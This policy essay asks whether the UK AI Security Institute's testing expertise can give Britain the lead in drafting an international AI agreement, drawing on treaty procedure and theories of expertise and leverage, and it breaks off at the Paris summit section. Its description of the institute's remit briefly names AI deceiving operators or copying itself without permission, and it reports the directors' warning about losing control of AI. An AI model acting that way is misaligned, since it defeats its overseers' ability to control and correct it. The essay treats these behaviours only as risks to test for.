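# Can the UK AI Security Institute's technical standing give Britain the lead in drafting an international AI agreement?

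## The institute and what it means to draft an agreement

The AI Security Institute is a research body inside the British government. Its staff test frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and advise ministers on what those models can do and what might go wrong with them. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave the institute a more diplomatic task. Before the G20 group of large economies meets in Miami in December, it is to publish details of new international standards for discussion, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham hopes to use it to reach an agreement on AI safety that he calls the Manchester Compact.

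Burnham was acting on a warning from the institute's directors, dated the day before, in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They also knew of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The people who assessed the danger will now write an early paper on what governments might do about it. Whether that gives Britain the lead in the drafting depends on what kind of body the institute is and on how international texts are produced, which is less orderly than "drafting an agreement" suggests.

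### A testing body inside a ministry

Michelle Donelan (2023), then technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced the institute on 26 October 2023. Then called the AI Safety Institute, it opened on 2 November, the second day of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. The United States, Singapore and the AI company Google DeepMind had already agreed to partner with it, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

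The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) created the institute in 2023 out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up earlier that year. The taskforce had recruited researchers, and the leading companies had pledged to give it priority access to their models. According to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would test advanced systems, do basic research on making them safe, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public.

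Testing is the best-known part of the job. An evaluation, in the institute's sense, is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The founding paper listed four areas to cover:

- abilities that could help someone do harm, such as assistance with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons
- effects on society, including manipulation and biased outputs
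- the strength of the safeguards around a system
- abilities that might lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving operators or copying itself without permission

DSIT said that the institute's tests would not be pass or fail, and that the institute would not certify any system as "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release one. By April 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at DSIT, told Parliament that the findings lead companies to change models before they deploy them (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

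The advice from this work is mostly explanation. On the day Burnham spoke, the AI Security Institute published its *Technical primer* on how companies use AI systems to build the next generation of AI systems. It covers what developers could do about the risks and what evidence would help governments keep track, and it includes the possibility that progress might slow down as well as speed up. This is useful to a negotiator, but it is far from being a draft article of an agreement.

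The institute got its present name on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. His written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), presented the new name as a better fit for priorities the team had "always focussed on".

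The founding paper does not support him, since it listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to test for. Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, goes further in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* and treats the renaming as a sharp turn away from AI safety, in step with Washington. Rachovitsa argues that the institute now looks only at security risks, meaning attacks by malicious outsiders. That probably overstates the narrowing, because the directors' letter of November 2026 is about humans losing control of AI, which needs no attacker. But the dropped subjects do matter for drafting, because a government that wants an international text to address fairness or discrimination has less reason to look to the institute for the wording than one worried about cyberattacks.

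The institute's legal position is weak. According to its website, the AI Security Institute is a directorate of DSIT, so its staff answer to a minister. No act of Parliament created it or gave it powers. A minister could rename it in a speech, and can tell it what to work on. Ten days after Munich, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

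No minister has given the institute authority over companies. It cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, and changing that would take legislation. When asked in Parliament in July 2025 whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark talked about regulators in general and announced no such plan (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). Burnham wants common international principles before a domestic AI bill and has set no timetable for the bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is slightly awkward for Britain, which wants other countries to agree on independent evaluation of AI risks while its own testing body depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests.

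The institute is not a regulator, and DSIT said so at the founding. It is not a diplomatic service either. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the rules for making treaties, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can commit their country to a treaty by virtue of their office. Almost anyone else needs a document called "full powers" to sign one. An institute scientist can join the British delegation and advise the negotiator, but cannot bind Britain to a treaty without that document.

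### From first proposal to adopted text

Take an imagined agreement under which outside testers would examine every frontier model before its release. Suppose Britain proposes it.

At first, a government has an idea but no text. Its ministers and diplomats look for a forum whose members will take it up, and those governments agree on a mandate, which sets the subject of the talks, the participants, the deadline and sometimes whether the result will be legally binding. Diplomats can spend months on a mandate, because anything it leaves out is hard to add later.

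Next, governments and any expert bodies they invite circulate working papers, which are short documents that set out facts and options without committing anyone. This stage would suit the institute best. Its staff could explain how long a serious test takes, what kind of access testers need, and which dangerous abilities anyone can measure with confidence. Other governments would send papers too, perhaps on trade secrets or on who pays for testing in countries that have no testers.

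The penholder is the state or person who writes and revises the working draft. This may be one government, two governments jointly, an official in a permanent secretariat, or the chair. The penholder chooses the definitions, the order of the articles and what to leave out. Other delegations can change all of this, but they have to ask, and to spend time and favours on each request, which is much of what makes the role valuable.

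The delegations now go through the draft line by line, on instructions from their capitals. Where they disagree, the penholder or the secretariat puts the competing words in square brackets. After a few rounds the central article of the imagined agreement might look like this:

> Each Party [shall] [should] ensure that developers give [a competent public body] [an independent evaluator] access to a frontier model [at least 30 days] before its release.

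Technical expertise helps with some of the brackets more than others. Experienced testers can say whether 30 days is enough, and a delegation that ignores them will look foolish. They can also give some guidance on who is competent to run the tests. They have no special standing on the choice between "shall" and "should", which depends on whether a government is willing to take on a duty. In many negotiations, the delegations send the measurable questions to a smaller group of specialists, who write a technical annex, the part of an agreement that holds definitions, thresholds, test methods and procedures. The annex to an AI agreement would have to define "frontier model", and much of the agreement's force would depend on that definition.

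If delegations stop resolving the bracketed text, the chair may step in. The chair talks to delegations separately, works out what each could accept, and issues a chair's text, a draft in the chair's own name that proposes compromises on the disputed wording. No delegation has agreed to this draft, and any of them can refuse to work from it. But it tends to come late, when the alternative is ending the talks without an agreement, so it carries more weight than an earlier draft by the chair would have.

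In the last stage, adoption, senior officials or ministers bargain away the few remaining brackets, lawyers check the wording, and the governments adopt the text under the forum's rules. Some conferences vote, but the G20 works by consensus, as The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* notes, so a single determined member can keep a sentence out.

Real negotiations don't follow these steps in order. A government may show a complete draft to friendly governments before any mandate exists, and working papers keep arriving long after the first draft. A paper from the institute before Miami would come near the beginning, somewhere between a proposal and a working paper, with nearly all the bargaining still to come.

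### What "leading" can mean

British governments have long said they play a leading role in AI diplomacy. DSIT made this claim in the institute's founding paper, citing the money spent on the taskforce and the hosting of the Bletchley summit as evidence. Both are real contributions, but neither involves writing an agreement, and "leading role" can refer to at least four different jobs.

Of the tasks involved in drafting an agreement, calling the meeting is the one Britain has most clearly done. Whoever calls the meeting chooses its subject, date and guest list. At Bletchley, Britain got the United States and China to endorse the same declaration. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* lists 28 countries as signatories, while Rachovitsa counts 29 by including the European Union.

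Chairing is a separate job, and it can go to countries with little weight in the field. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the UN General Assembly's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Neither country is home to a leading frontier developer. A chair needs the other participants' acceptance more than it needs expertise, and a small state with little at stake may find that acceptance easier to get.

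Holding the pen means controlling the working draft between rounds of negotiation. Drafting authority is a claim to this job specifically. A government has it when others accept its ability to put forward the text from which they negotiate. Their acceptance matters because any government can circulate a draft, and the others are free to ignore it.

The institute already supplies technical advice. The clearest international example is the scientific report on AI risk that the Bletchley governments agreed to commission. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group of academics who wrote it, and the institute housed the secretariat that supported him. DSIT specified from the start that the report would make no policy recommendations. This limit presumably made it easier for governments with opposed policies to back the report, and it also kept the experts out of work on the political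 text.

One government can do all four jobs at once, and a host often tries to. But doing one well doesn't automatically entitle it to do another.

### Treaty or declaration

The kind of text also matters. A treaty binds the states that join it under international law. They usually sign first and ratify later, after getting the approval their constitutions require. The British government normally has to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. A state that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong against the other parties, even if no court can do much about it. One AI treaty predates the present British proposal. It is a framework convention drawn up by the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, to protect human rights and democracy where AI is used. Rachovitsa calls it the first treaty on AI and credits Britain with helping to build political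 consensus during the negotiations.

A political declaration records what governments intend to do, and they can adopt it quickly because it needs no ratification. A government that ignores one loses some reputation and perhaps some goodwill. In the Bletchley Declaration, for example, governments committed to identifying AI risks of shared concern and building a common scientific understanding of them, but no court could enforce those commitments.

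An agreement's title doesn't determine whether it is legally binding, so a "compact" could be a treaty or a political declaration. Lawyers look at whether the states meant to create legal duties, as indicated by words like "shall" and clauses on ratification and entry into force. G20 leaders normally adopt political texts at their summits, so the Manchester Compact would probably be a declaration too, unless Britain proposes a binding text.

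Choosing a treaty over a declaration would affect the institute's influence in two opposing ways. A declaration can leave "frontier model" vague without causing problems, but under a treaty someone may one day have to show that a particular model crossed the threshold, so the drafters need people who know what a test can establish. However, governments guard the wording of a treaty more closely and send more lawyers to negotiate it.

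### Three views of what expertise earns

The institute's assets are early access to models, open-source tools such as its testing software Inspect, a large technical staff, and partnerships with the companies that build the models. The companies withheld early access for 17 days in autumn 2026 at the White House's request, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

One view is that these assets qualify Britain to draft the agreement itself, because the "technically grounded international governance" that DSIT promised in 2023 needs an author who understands the technology. A second view is that the drafting role depends on office and leverage. On this view, a G20 presidency can put Britain in front, but Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) judges that Britain still needs the United States and China on board. The third view is that expertise qualifies Britain to write the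 technical annex, while others write the political text. This is consistent with the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which disclaims any wish to mandate requirements and offers to help develop practices that "could later inform formal technical standards".

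## The view that technical standing earns the drafting role

The argument that the institute's expertise should put the pen in British hands goes roughly like this:

1. Governments are unsure how dangerous frontier AI is, and unsure what would make it safer.
2. They turn to the people who can measure the danger.
3. To measure anything, those people have to decide what counts, and governments then discuss the problem in those terms.
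4. The first workable definitions become the draft that everyone else amends.

Someone can accept all four steps without believing that other governments admire Britain, because those governments only need a text, and Britain would have one ready first.

One of the AI Security Institute's findings shows how its measurements can define the terms of an agreement. An agreement that covered only frontier models would need a rule for models slightly behind the frontier that are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The institute tested open and closed models on cyber tasks and found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. To get these numbers, its staff had to choose the tasks, decide what counted as success and pick the closed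 models for comparison. A government that writes "within six months of the frontier" into an agreement will inherit those choices, probably without noticing.

The last step depends on a draft being harder to replace than to amend. Suppose delegations meet to negotiate the imagined agreement on testing before release, and Britain brings a definition of "frontier model" that its testers already use. To replace it, a delegation that dislikes it has to write its own definition and show that someone can apply it in practice, and few governments have the staff for that. Changing a number in the British text is much easier. So even a sceptical delegation may amend Britain's words, particularly if the talks have a deadline.

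### Experts as interpreters

Much of the theory behind this argument comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, asked how governments work out what they want when they don't understand the technical side of a problem. His answer was that they often rely on an epistemic community, which he defined as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share four things:

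- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for judging whether a claim in their field is valid
- a common policy project, to which they apply their skills in the belief that people will be better off for it

In Haas's account, officials who don't understand a problem may not know their country's interests in it. Experts explain the causes, the likely results of each policy and sometimes who would win and lose. Officials use that explanation to work out those interests, then try to persuade their counterparts abroad. Experts can also narrow the choice by telling officials which options won't work. Haas quotes another political scientist, E. E. Schattschneider, on this point: "The definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power." Experts who take posts in ministries and international secretariats keep their explanation in use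 after the original crisis has passed.

Haas's claim expresses the third step of the British case about as well as its defenders could hope, but he attached conditions, and AI meets only some of them.

The uncertainty must be the kind that arises when states depend on each other's choices and can only partly estimate the consequences of acting. AI fits this well because a country with careful rules is still exposed to models from elsewhere, and even the institute's directors can't say with confidence what is coming. Officials also often need a shock before they seek outside help, and Haas noted that experts can cause the shock themselves when their findings reach the news. The directors' letter of November 2026 comes close to this, although, according to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham asked the institute to publish it.

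Haas expected experts to matter most where officials have no strong views and are regulating something for the first time. Those conditions fit AI better in 2023 than they do now. The European Union has since passed a long and detailed AI law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that President Donald Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but has called warnings of an existential threat a "HOAX". The institute would be trying to change officials' minds, which is harder than advising officials who have no strong views.

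Experts also need to agree with each other. Haas observed that when experts split into factions and the evidence is ambiguous, governments tend to decide on political grounds. AI researchers disagree openly about how likely humans are to lose control of AI. But they may not need to agree on much. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control belonged to several factions that shared common ground against their rivals. For AI, the common ground could be modest, perhaps that governments need independent tests whatever experts think about the risk of extinction.

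A more serious difficulty for Britain is who belongs to the community. The institute is part of a government department, and Haas distinguished epistemic communities from bureaucracies, which he thought operate largely to preserve their missions and budgets. An AI community in his sense would include many of the institute's scientists, but also some of the academics who wrote Bengio's report and evaluators at companies and non-profits in several countries. Haas expected such a transnational network to have more lasting influence than a national one. So if AI safety experts fit his theory well, there is less reason to credit their influence to one government.

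Defenders can answer that Haas allowed for ideas that take hold in one state's agencies and spread from there. In *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*, a written answer in the House of Lords in March 2026, Baroness Lloyd of Effra (2026) said that other countries had created similar institutes "in UK AISI's image". Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten such countries, which often had British help. This is decent evidence that governments have copied the institution, but a government can copy a testing body without wanting the British ministry behind it to write a treaty. The arms control precedent is also less encouraging than it looks, because Adler's experts were American. The United States was one of the two states essential to nuclear arms control, and Britain has no such position in AI.

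It is hard to say how often experts have this kind of influence. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that the concept had developed little since the 1992 volume and that most researchers had looked narrowly at groups of scientists, usually in single cases. Scholars interested in expert influence have a reason to pick cases where experts were influential, so their work is better evidence that experts can shape an agreement than that they usually do.

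### Ideas in a negotiation

In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), the political scientist Oran Young described three kinds of leadership in the talks that create international institutions. Intellectual leadership comes from people whose ideas shape how negotiators see the problem, structural leadership rests on power, and entrepreneurial leadership rests on skill at making deals. Young thought leadership helps explain both whether the parties reach agreement and what goes into the text. He also thought ideas can have an independent effect, even though interested parties try to control them. Both points support the view that the institute's technical standing can earn Britain the drafting role.

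Young's condition is that the different kinds of leadership have to work together, since he thought much of the work of making agreements happened in the interplay between them. In the talks on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, he attributed American success at one stage partly to the scientific case against CFCs, which was gaining support in Germany and weakening the common position of Germany, France and Britain. The United States had diplomatic weight as well as this scientific argument. The institute could supply the argument for an AI agreement, but someone else would have to supply the diplomatic weight.

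Being early helps intellectual leaders because their ideas must compete with other people's. Britain's position is probably strongest on timing. An institute paper published before the Miami summit would reach delegations while most of them were still deciding what an AI agreement was for.

### Britain as honest broker

British ministers usually argue from Britain's neutrality as well as its expertise. In September 2026, before the UN General Assembly, Burnham told reporters that Britain was "uniquely positioned to play a leadership role on AI", according to Stanciuc. He cited its relationships with the EU, the United States and China, and said that British expertise, including the institute's, could help it act as an "honest broker".

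Narayan, by then attending cabinet as AI minister, told an audience at Imperial College London in October that Britain would play its part internationally "by virtue of our capability" and the trust it had built. In the speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised the institute "a significant role in shaping our collective understanding of technical standards". He compared the present with 1833, when the government appointed four factory inspectors because earlier laws protecting children in mills had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison is a good argument for hiring experts but a weaker one for letting them draft the rules, since the inspectors' main job was to enforce an act that Parliament had passed.

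Cavanaugh and Camilleri give the clearest version of the argument from outside government. They think the institute is "uniquely placed to play an honest broker role", because of its staff and because it is "not a product of either AI superpower". But the role they have in mind is in research, and they don't propose that the institute draft an international agreement. They want it to work with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, on one or more large technical problems, such as AI verification or ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. Their argument could extend to drafting, because states that trust Britain to develop the tools for checking compliance might also trust it to write the clauses on checking. That seems plausible for those clauses, but much less so for the ones on what states must do.

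The institute is also less neutral than the phrase suggests, because neutrality depends on whom it works with as well as where it comes from. Baroness Lloyd said that the institute works "particularly closely" with Britain's security partners on shared national security matters, and that it has a cooperation agreement with its American counterpart. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably regard it as the testing arm of a close American ally. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with both the United States and China, but describes its path as delicate as calls for regulation grow.

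Brokering an agreement is also in some tension with writing it. A broker helps others agree, which is easier without a text of its own. Burnham has named his proposed compact after a British city and listed four "guardrails" for it. One is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office. A government that objects to such checks will see Britain as a party to the dispute.

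Defenders can reply that chairs often make proposals, and that Britain has less commercial interest in the outcome than the United States or China. The second point is fair, although Google DeepMind is headquartered in London.

### People and money

The evidence that the AI Security Institute is capable is stronger than the evidence that it is neutral. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Narayan gave a similar figure in October 2026. The staff also have substantial computing resources.

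The institute has recruited these people while paying less than the private sector. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count this among its successes, and it is unusual for a government department. But the companies the institute tests can outbid it for its staff. Its most senior people also matter a good deal. Jade Leung, who played a leading part in setting up the institute and building its research programme, stepped back from her full-time job as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026. She stays on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). If intellectual leadership belongs to individuals, as Young's emphasis on them implies, Britain can lose some of it whenever one of them changes jobs.

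Ministers and journalists have used several funding totals, so the figures need careful reading. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, partly to develop technical standards. Other sums from the same weeks cover much more than the institute. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, singled out the money for cyber defence, and Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported a total of more than £700 million.

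| Sum | What it pays for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| £120 million | The AI Security Institute | HM Treasury |
| £130 million | AI cyber defence: £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that finds vulnerabilities | Stan; HM Treasury |
| £165 million | Biosecurity, including a new AI Biosecurity Lab | HM Treasury |
| £500 million | Testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils | Prime Minister's Office |
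| Over £700 million | AI safety and British technology firms | Koopman |

The institute's £120 million is less than a quarter of the £500 million that Burnham's office cites, and about a sixth of the largest total. Burnham's office also mentions £200 million from the previous spending review, again without separating the institute's share. The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million covers, so nobody can work out an annual budget from it. The new money alone is more than the £100 million that the taskforce that became the institute started with in 2023, which is a large commitment to a body of this size.

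The institute's closest equivalents abroad are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Commerce Department, and the European AI Office, in the European Commission. Their legal powers are a better basis for comparison than their headcounts, which would mislead because the European office also employs lawyers and policy staff to apply the EU's AI Act. Under that act the Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine the developers. The British institute has none of these powers. The American centre is part of the US government, which interrupted the British institute's early access in autumn 2026, and most of the leading developers are based in the United States.

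Britain's advantage over both is its testing experience, but that advantage may not last. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. They also warn against overstretching the technical staff, whom they call the institute's most critical asset. Drafting would add to the staff's work. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to the AI companies, and many of the same hundred or so people would have to write international standards while still testing new models. The extra money will help, but it won't make much difference at the 2027 summit unless the institute hires and trains people before then.

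### From adviser to author

All of this makes it likely that other governments will consult the institute. The weakest step in the argument is the one from being consulted to leading the drafting, and Haas gives it little support. He advised researchers looking for members of an epistemic community to check the delegation lists for intergovernmental meetings, and to find out who drafts the background reports and briefs the diplomats. These people can have a lot of influence on a negotiation without leading the drafting, and Haas was explicit that decision makers still choose the policy.

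He also reported some discouraging results from earlier research. Studies had found that scientists' effect on American policy was slight and short-lived. Many foreign ministries had resisted technical ministries that moved into their territory. Direct links between specialists in different governments tended to weaken as an issue became politically important, because senior politicians took it over.

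That last finding is awkward for the institute, since its warnings have helped to make AI politically important. Burnham now chairs a cabinet committee on AI and has himself raised the subject with the heads of the leading companies, according to the Prime Minister's Office. He has also announced the four guardrails, while the institute has yet to publish its standards. So even inside the British government, the prime minister set the political principles and the scientists are to supply the detail. Ministers' descriptions of the institute's work fit this arrangement. Baroness Lloyd spoke of "informing" international governance, and Narayan of shaping an understanding of standards.

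Defenders can reasonably reply that the line between advising and drafting is less clear than this suggests. A diplomat may write the main article of an agreement, but the people who define "frontier model" decide which companies it affects. Haas noted that governments sometimes call in experts to justify a decision they have already made, and that the experts may still move the policy towards goals the politicians never intended. Burnham may want the institute's paper mainly to support his compact, and find that it commits him to more than he planned.

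This reply supports the institute's influence more than Britain's claim to lead the drafting. Once the institute publishes a good definition, any government can use it. American officials could put it into an American draft, or a UN secretariat could copy it into one that Britain doesn't control. The institute's scientists might be quite happy with that, because they care more about governments adopting sound tests than about whose draft the tests appear in. For Burnham the result would be mixed, because the agreement would contain British definitions but another government would decide what they were used for.

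## The view that drafting follows office and leverage

People who hold the second view think delegations work from one country's draft and ignore another's because of the governments behind them. Having a good definition doesn't explain the choice, since any government can copy one. The drafting government may hold an office that the others have agreed to, such as the chair. It may be able to reward governments that accept the text and punish those that refuse. Or it may control the thing being regulated, so that an agreement without it would have little to regulate.

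A government in any of these positions can hire scientists, ask an ally for some, or read what the institute publishes. But the institute can't turn its test results into a G20 presidency or data centres. If this is right, Britain's best claim to draft the Manchester Compact is its 2027 G20 presidency, which it would hold even if the institute had never existed.

### Knowledge that governments already have

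In *A New Statecraft?* (1999), the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik asked why governments with "millions of diverse and highly trained professional employees" would need ideas from a handful of international officials. He studied the five major negotiations that created and reformed the European Community, from the Treaty of Rome in the 1950s to the Maastricht Treaty in the 1990s. The Community's officials had no formal powers in these talks and could only persuade. Moravcsik found that their interventions were generally late, redundant or futile. They played a unique role only in the negotiation of the Single European Act in the 1980s, where they helped governments reach a deal more efficiently but did not shift its terms towards their own preferences.

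He also complained that scholars who credited energetic officials with successful negotiations hadn't asked whether a government would have done the same job if those officials had not taken part.

In *Theory and Method in the Study of International Negotiation*, a reply to Oran Young, Moravcsik set two conditions for influencing a negotiation through information or ideas. They must be scarce enough among governments to hinder a good agreement, and the would-be leader must have privileged access to them. He was writing about international civil servants, and the institute belongs to a national government, so his findings don't carry over directly, but the conditions are still a useful test. Most governments can't evaluate a frontier model, so the institute's knowledge is scarce among them. But the United States has its own testing centre and most of the developers, and China has testing hubs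 in Beijing and Shanghai, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), written by the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI. The institute's knowledge is therefore most valuable to the governments with the least power over the outcome.

### Power and deal-making

Young's account of intellectual leadership supported the first view, but *Political leadership and regime formation* also describes leaders who depend much less on ideas. A structural leader acts for a state and turns its power into bargaining leverage by offering benefits to governments that accept its terms and threatening penalties for those that don't. An entrepreneurial leader, who might be a diplomat, uses negotiating skill to frame the issue to appeal to more delegations' interests, find terms they can accept, and build support for those terms.

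Power is not the same as leverage, and Young raised the question of whether power in one field is useful in another. Britain has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, but neither gives an American AI company much reason to open its models to foreign testers. Britain is stronger on entrepreneurial skill because it has a large and experienced diplomatic service, though those diplomats work for the Foreign Office, not the institute.

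### Choosing between workable agreements

Suppose the United States and Britain are negotiating the imagined agreement on testing before release, and only two versions would work. Either the developer's home government runs the tests, or a team from several countries does. The invented numbers below show how much each government values each outcome.

| Outcome | Value to the United States | Value to Britain |
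|---|---|---|
| Home government tests | 4 | 2 |
| International team tests | 2 | 4 |
| No agreement | 1 | 1 |

Both governments prefer either version to no agreement. Both versions are also on the Pareto frontier, meaning that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. More test data won't settle which to choose, because the two governments already understand the options and want different ones.

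Now suppose the United States decides that it can manage with its own domestic rules, and values no agreement at 3 instead of 1. It will refuse the international version, which is worth only 2 to it. Britain will still accept the home-government version, which is worth 2 to it, because no agreement is worth only 1. The United States gets the version it wants because it can do without an agreement, even if Britain circulated its draft first and wrote the better one.

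The political scientist Stephen Krasner made the general argument for this view in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). Scholars of international cooperation had mostly studied situations where governments miss an agreement that would benefit all of them, and where someone clever can help by pointing it out. Krasner thought that the main disputes in global communications were over which agreement to choose when one state could gain only if another lost, and that the states' relative power explained the result better than information or knowledge did.

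In two of his cases, radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites), states disagreed on basic principles and power was very unequal. No international rules developed, and the stronger states did as they pleased. In telecommunications and the allocation of radio frequencies, power was more evenly spread and every state stood to lose from chaos, so states did agree on rules. Agreement was easy while they only needed to avoid getting in each other's way. They fought harder once new technologies had shifted the balance of power and the choice of rule benefited some states more than others.

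AI negotiators will face both kinds of problem. A common format for reporting test results is close to pure coordination, and few governments would oppose the institute's proposal for one. Questions about who runs the tests and who may see the results are much more like the later disputes over frequencies. Krasner's evidence comes only from communications, so it can't show that power always matters more than knowledge, but it does show that power can decide contested questions even in a highly technical field.

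### Why states give power to a chair

Leverage can't fully explain who leads negotiations, since powerful states often let somebody else run the talks. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, explained this as a practical response to problems that states can't solve by bargaining among themselves.

States give a chair powers partly because an agenda can become overcrowded or unstable. If thirty governments each submit a proposal, they can spend months deciding what to discuss, so they let the chair set the order of business. Negotiators also hide what they would accept, because an opponent who knows their limit will push them to it. If everyone does this, talks can fail even though a deal exists that all of them would have taken. The chair can learn those limits in private and draft a text that falls within all of them. States also sometimes need one person to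 speak for the group to outsiders.

A chair who does these jobs learns things that no delegation knows. The chair also controls procedure, or, in Tallberg's words, "who gets to say what, when, how and to what effect". He expected chairs to use these advantages for their own benefit as well as the group's. Where several agreements would satisfy everyone, the chair can steer delegations towards the one it prefers. In the example above, this would mean picking the row of the table.

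Tallberg also counted technical knowledge among a chair's advantages, which makes it harder to treat expertise as a rival to office. But the chair gets most of this knowledge from the conference's secretariat, whose staff have built it up over years and serve whichever state holds the chair. Britain would also have the institute, and would presumably be better briefed than most chairs, but a chair without such an institute could still rely on the secretariat.

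A chair's influence is limited by the voting rule and by how the chair is chosen. Consensus leaves the chair fewer possible agreements to steer toward, because it has to satisfy every delegation, whereas under majority voting it can leave out the most extreme ones. States that elect one of their number as chair worry about giving it an unfair advantage and look for ways to control it. They can worry a little less when the chair rotates, as it does in the G20, because each state will get a turn and no turn lasts long.

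Tallberg's article is purely theoretical, but he tested its argument in a book on negotiations in the European Union and elsewhere. He also set out a competing account, in which a chair's influence comes from legitimacy and good arguments, and a chair who breaks the norm of impartiality soon loses that influence. Downie and Crump applied the theory to Australia's G20 presidency, where Downie had been on the chair's team. They found that members do hand over control to fix failures in the process, and that this gives the chair influence. They concluded, however, that existing theory misses important factors that restrict a G20 chair.

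### What Britain has to trade

The United States has the strongest position on nearly every measure of leverage over AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the leading models, are American. So is Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train such models, although a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 data showing the United States hosts the majority of the world's AI supercomputers, with China second. It gives private American investment in AI as $110 billion and expected Chinese investment in 2025 as $98 billion. These figures probably understate the gap, because the American one leaves out public money and the Chinese one doesn't appear to.

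The United States and China have different reasons for refusing a British draft. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that Washington has no incentive to constrain its companies through an international agreement when it could regulate them at home if it wanted to. This is the walk-away option from the example, and the United States could use it against almost any text. China has a more specific difficulty, because it can't accept checks that would give outsiders access to its training processes or to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Burnham's guardrail on independent checks could therefore be unacceptable to China, depending on what the experts would be allowed to see.

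Britain has less to offer or withhold. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American parent company. Britain could make testing a condition of access to its market, but that would risk investment it badly wants. Before Burnham proposed his compact, Wilkinson and colleagues observed that the government had promised AI regulation but then concentrated on attracting American investment and aligning its business environment more closely with the American one. The institute's tests are useful to developers because they find problems before customers do. But refusing to test a model is useless as a threat, because Britain would lose its view of the model and the developer could release it anyway. The White House can make a more effective threat, as it showed when companies withheld early access at its request in autumn 2026.

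Britain's best chance of adding to its leverage is probably to work with other countries. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that middle powers, meaning states with some influence but well behind the two leaders, increasingly see the need to cooperate, and it urges Britain to help. A group of them could offer developers a large market under one set of rules, which no single member could do. Its members would also have reason to listen to the institute, because they lack its knowledge. But many middle powers fear losing access to frontier technology, which weakens their position in bargaining with suppliers, and Wilkinson and colleagues think this fear has reduced their appetite for strict rules.

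### Britain's refusal in Paris

In February 2025, France hosted the Paris summit, the third in the series Britain had started at Bletchley. The summit is a good test of the two views because, by Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, Britain and the United States then had the strongest technical expertise on the main security risks from AI. If expertise earned the drafting role, the Paris declaration should have reflected what the British institute was working on.

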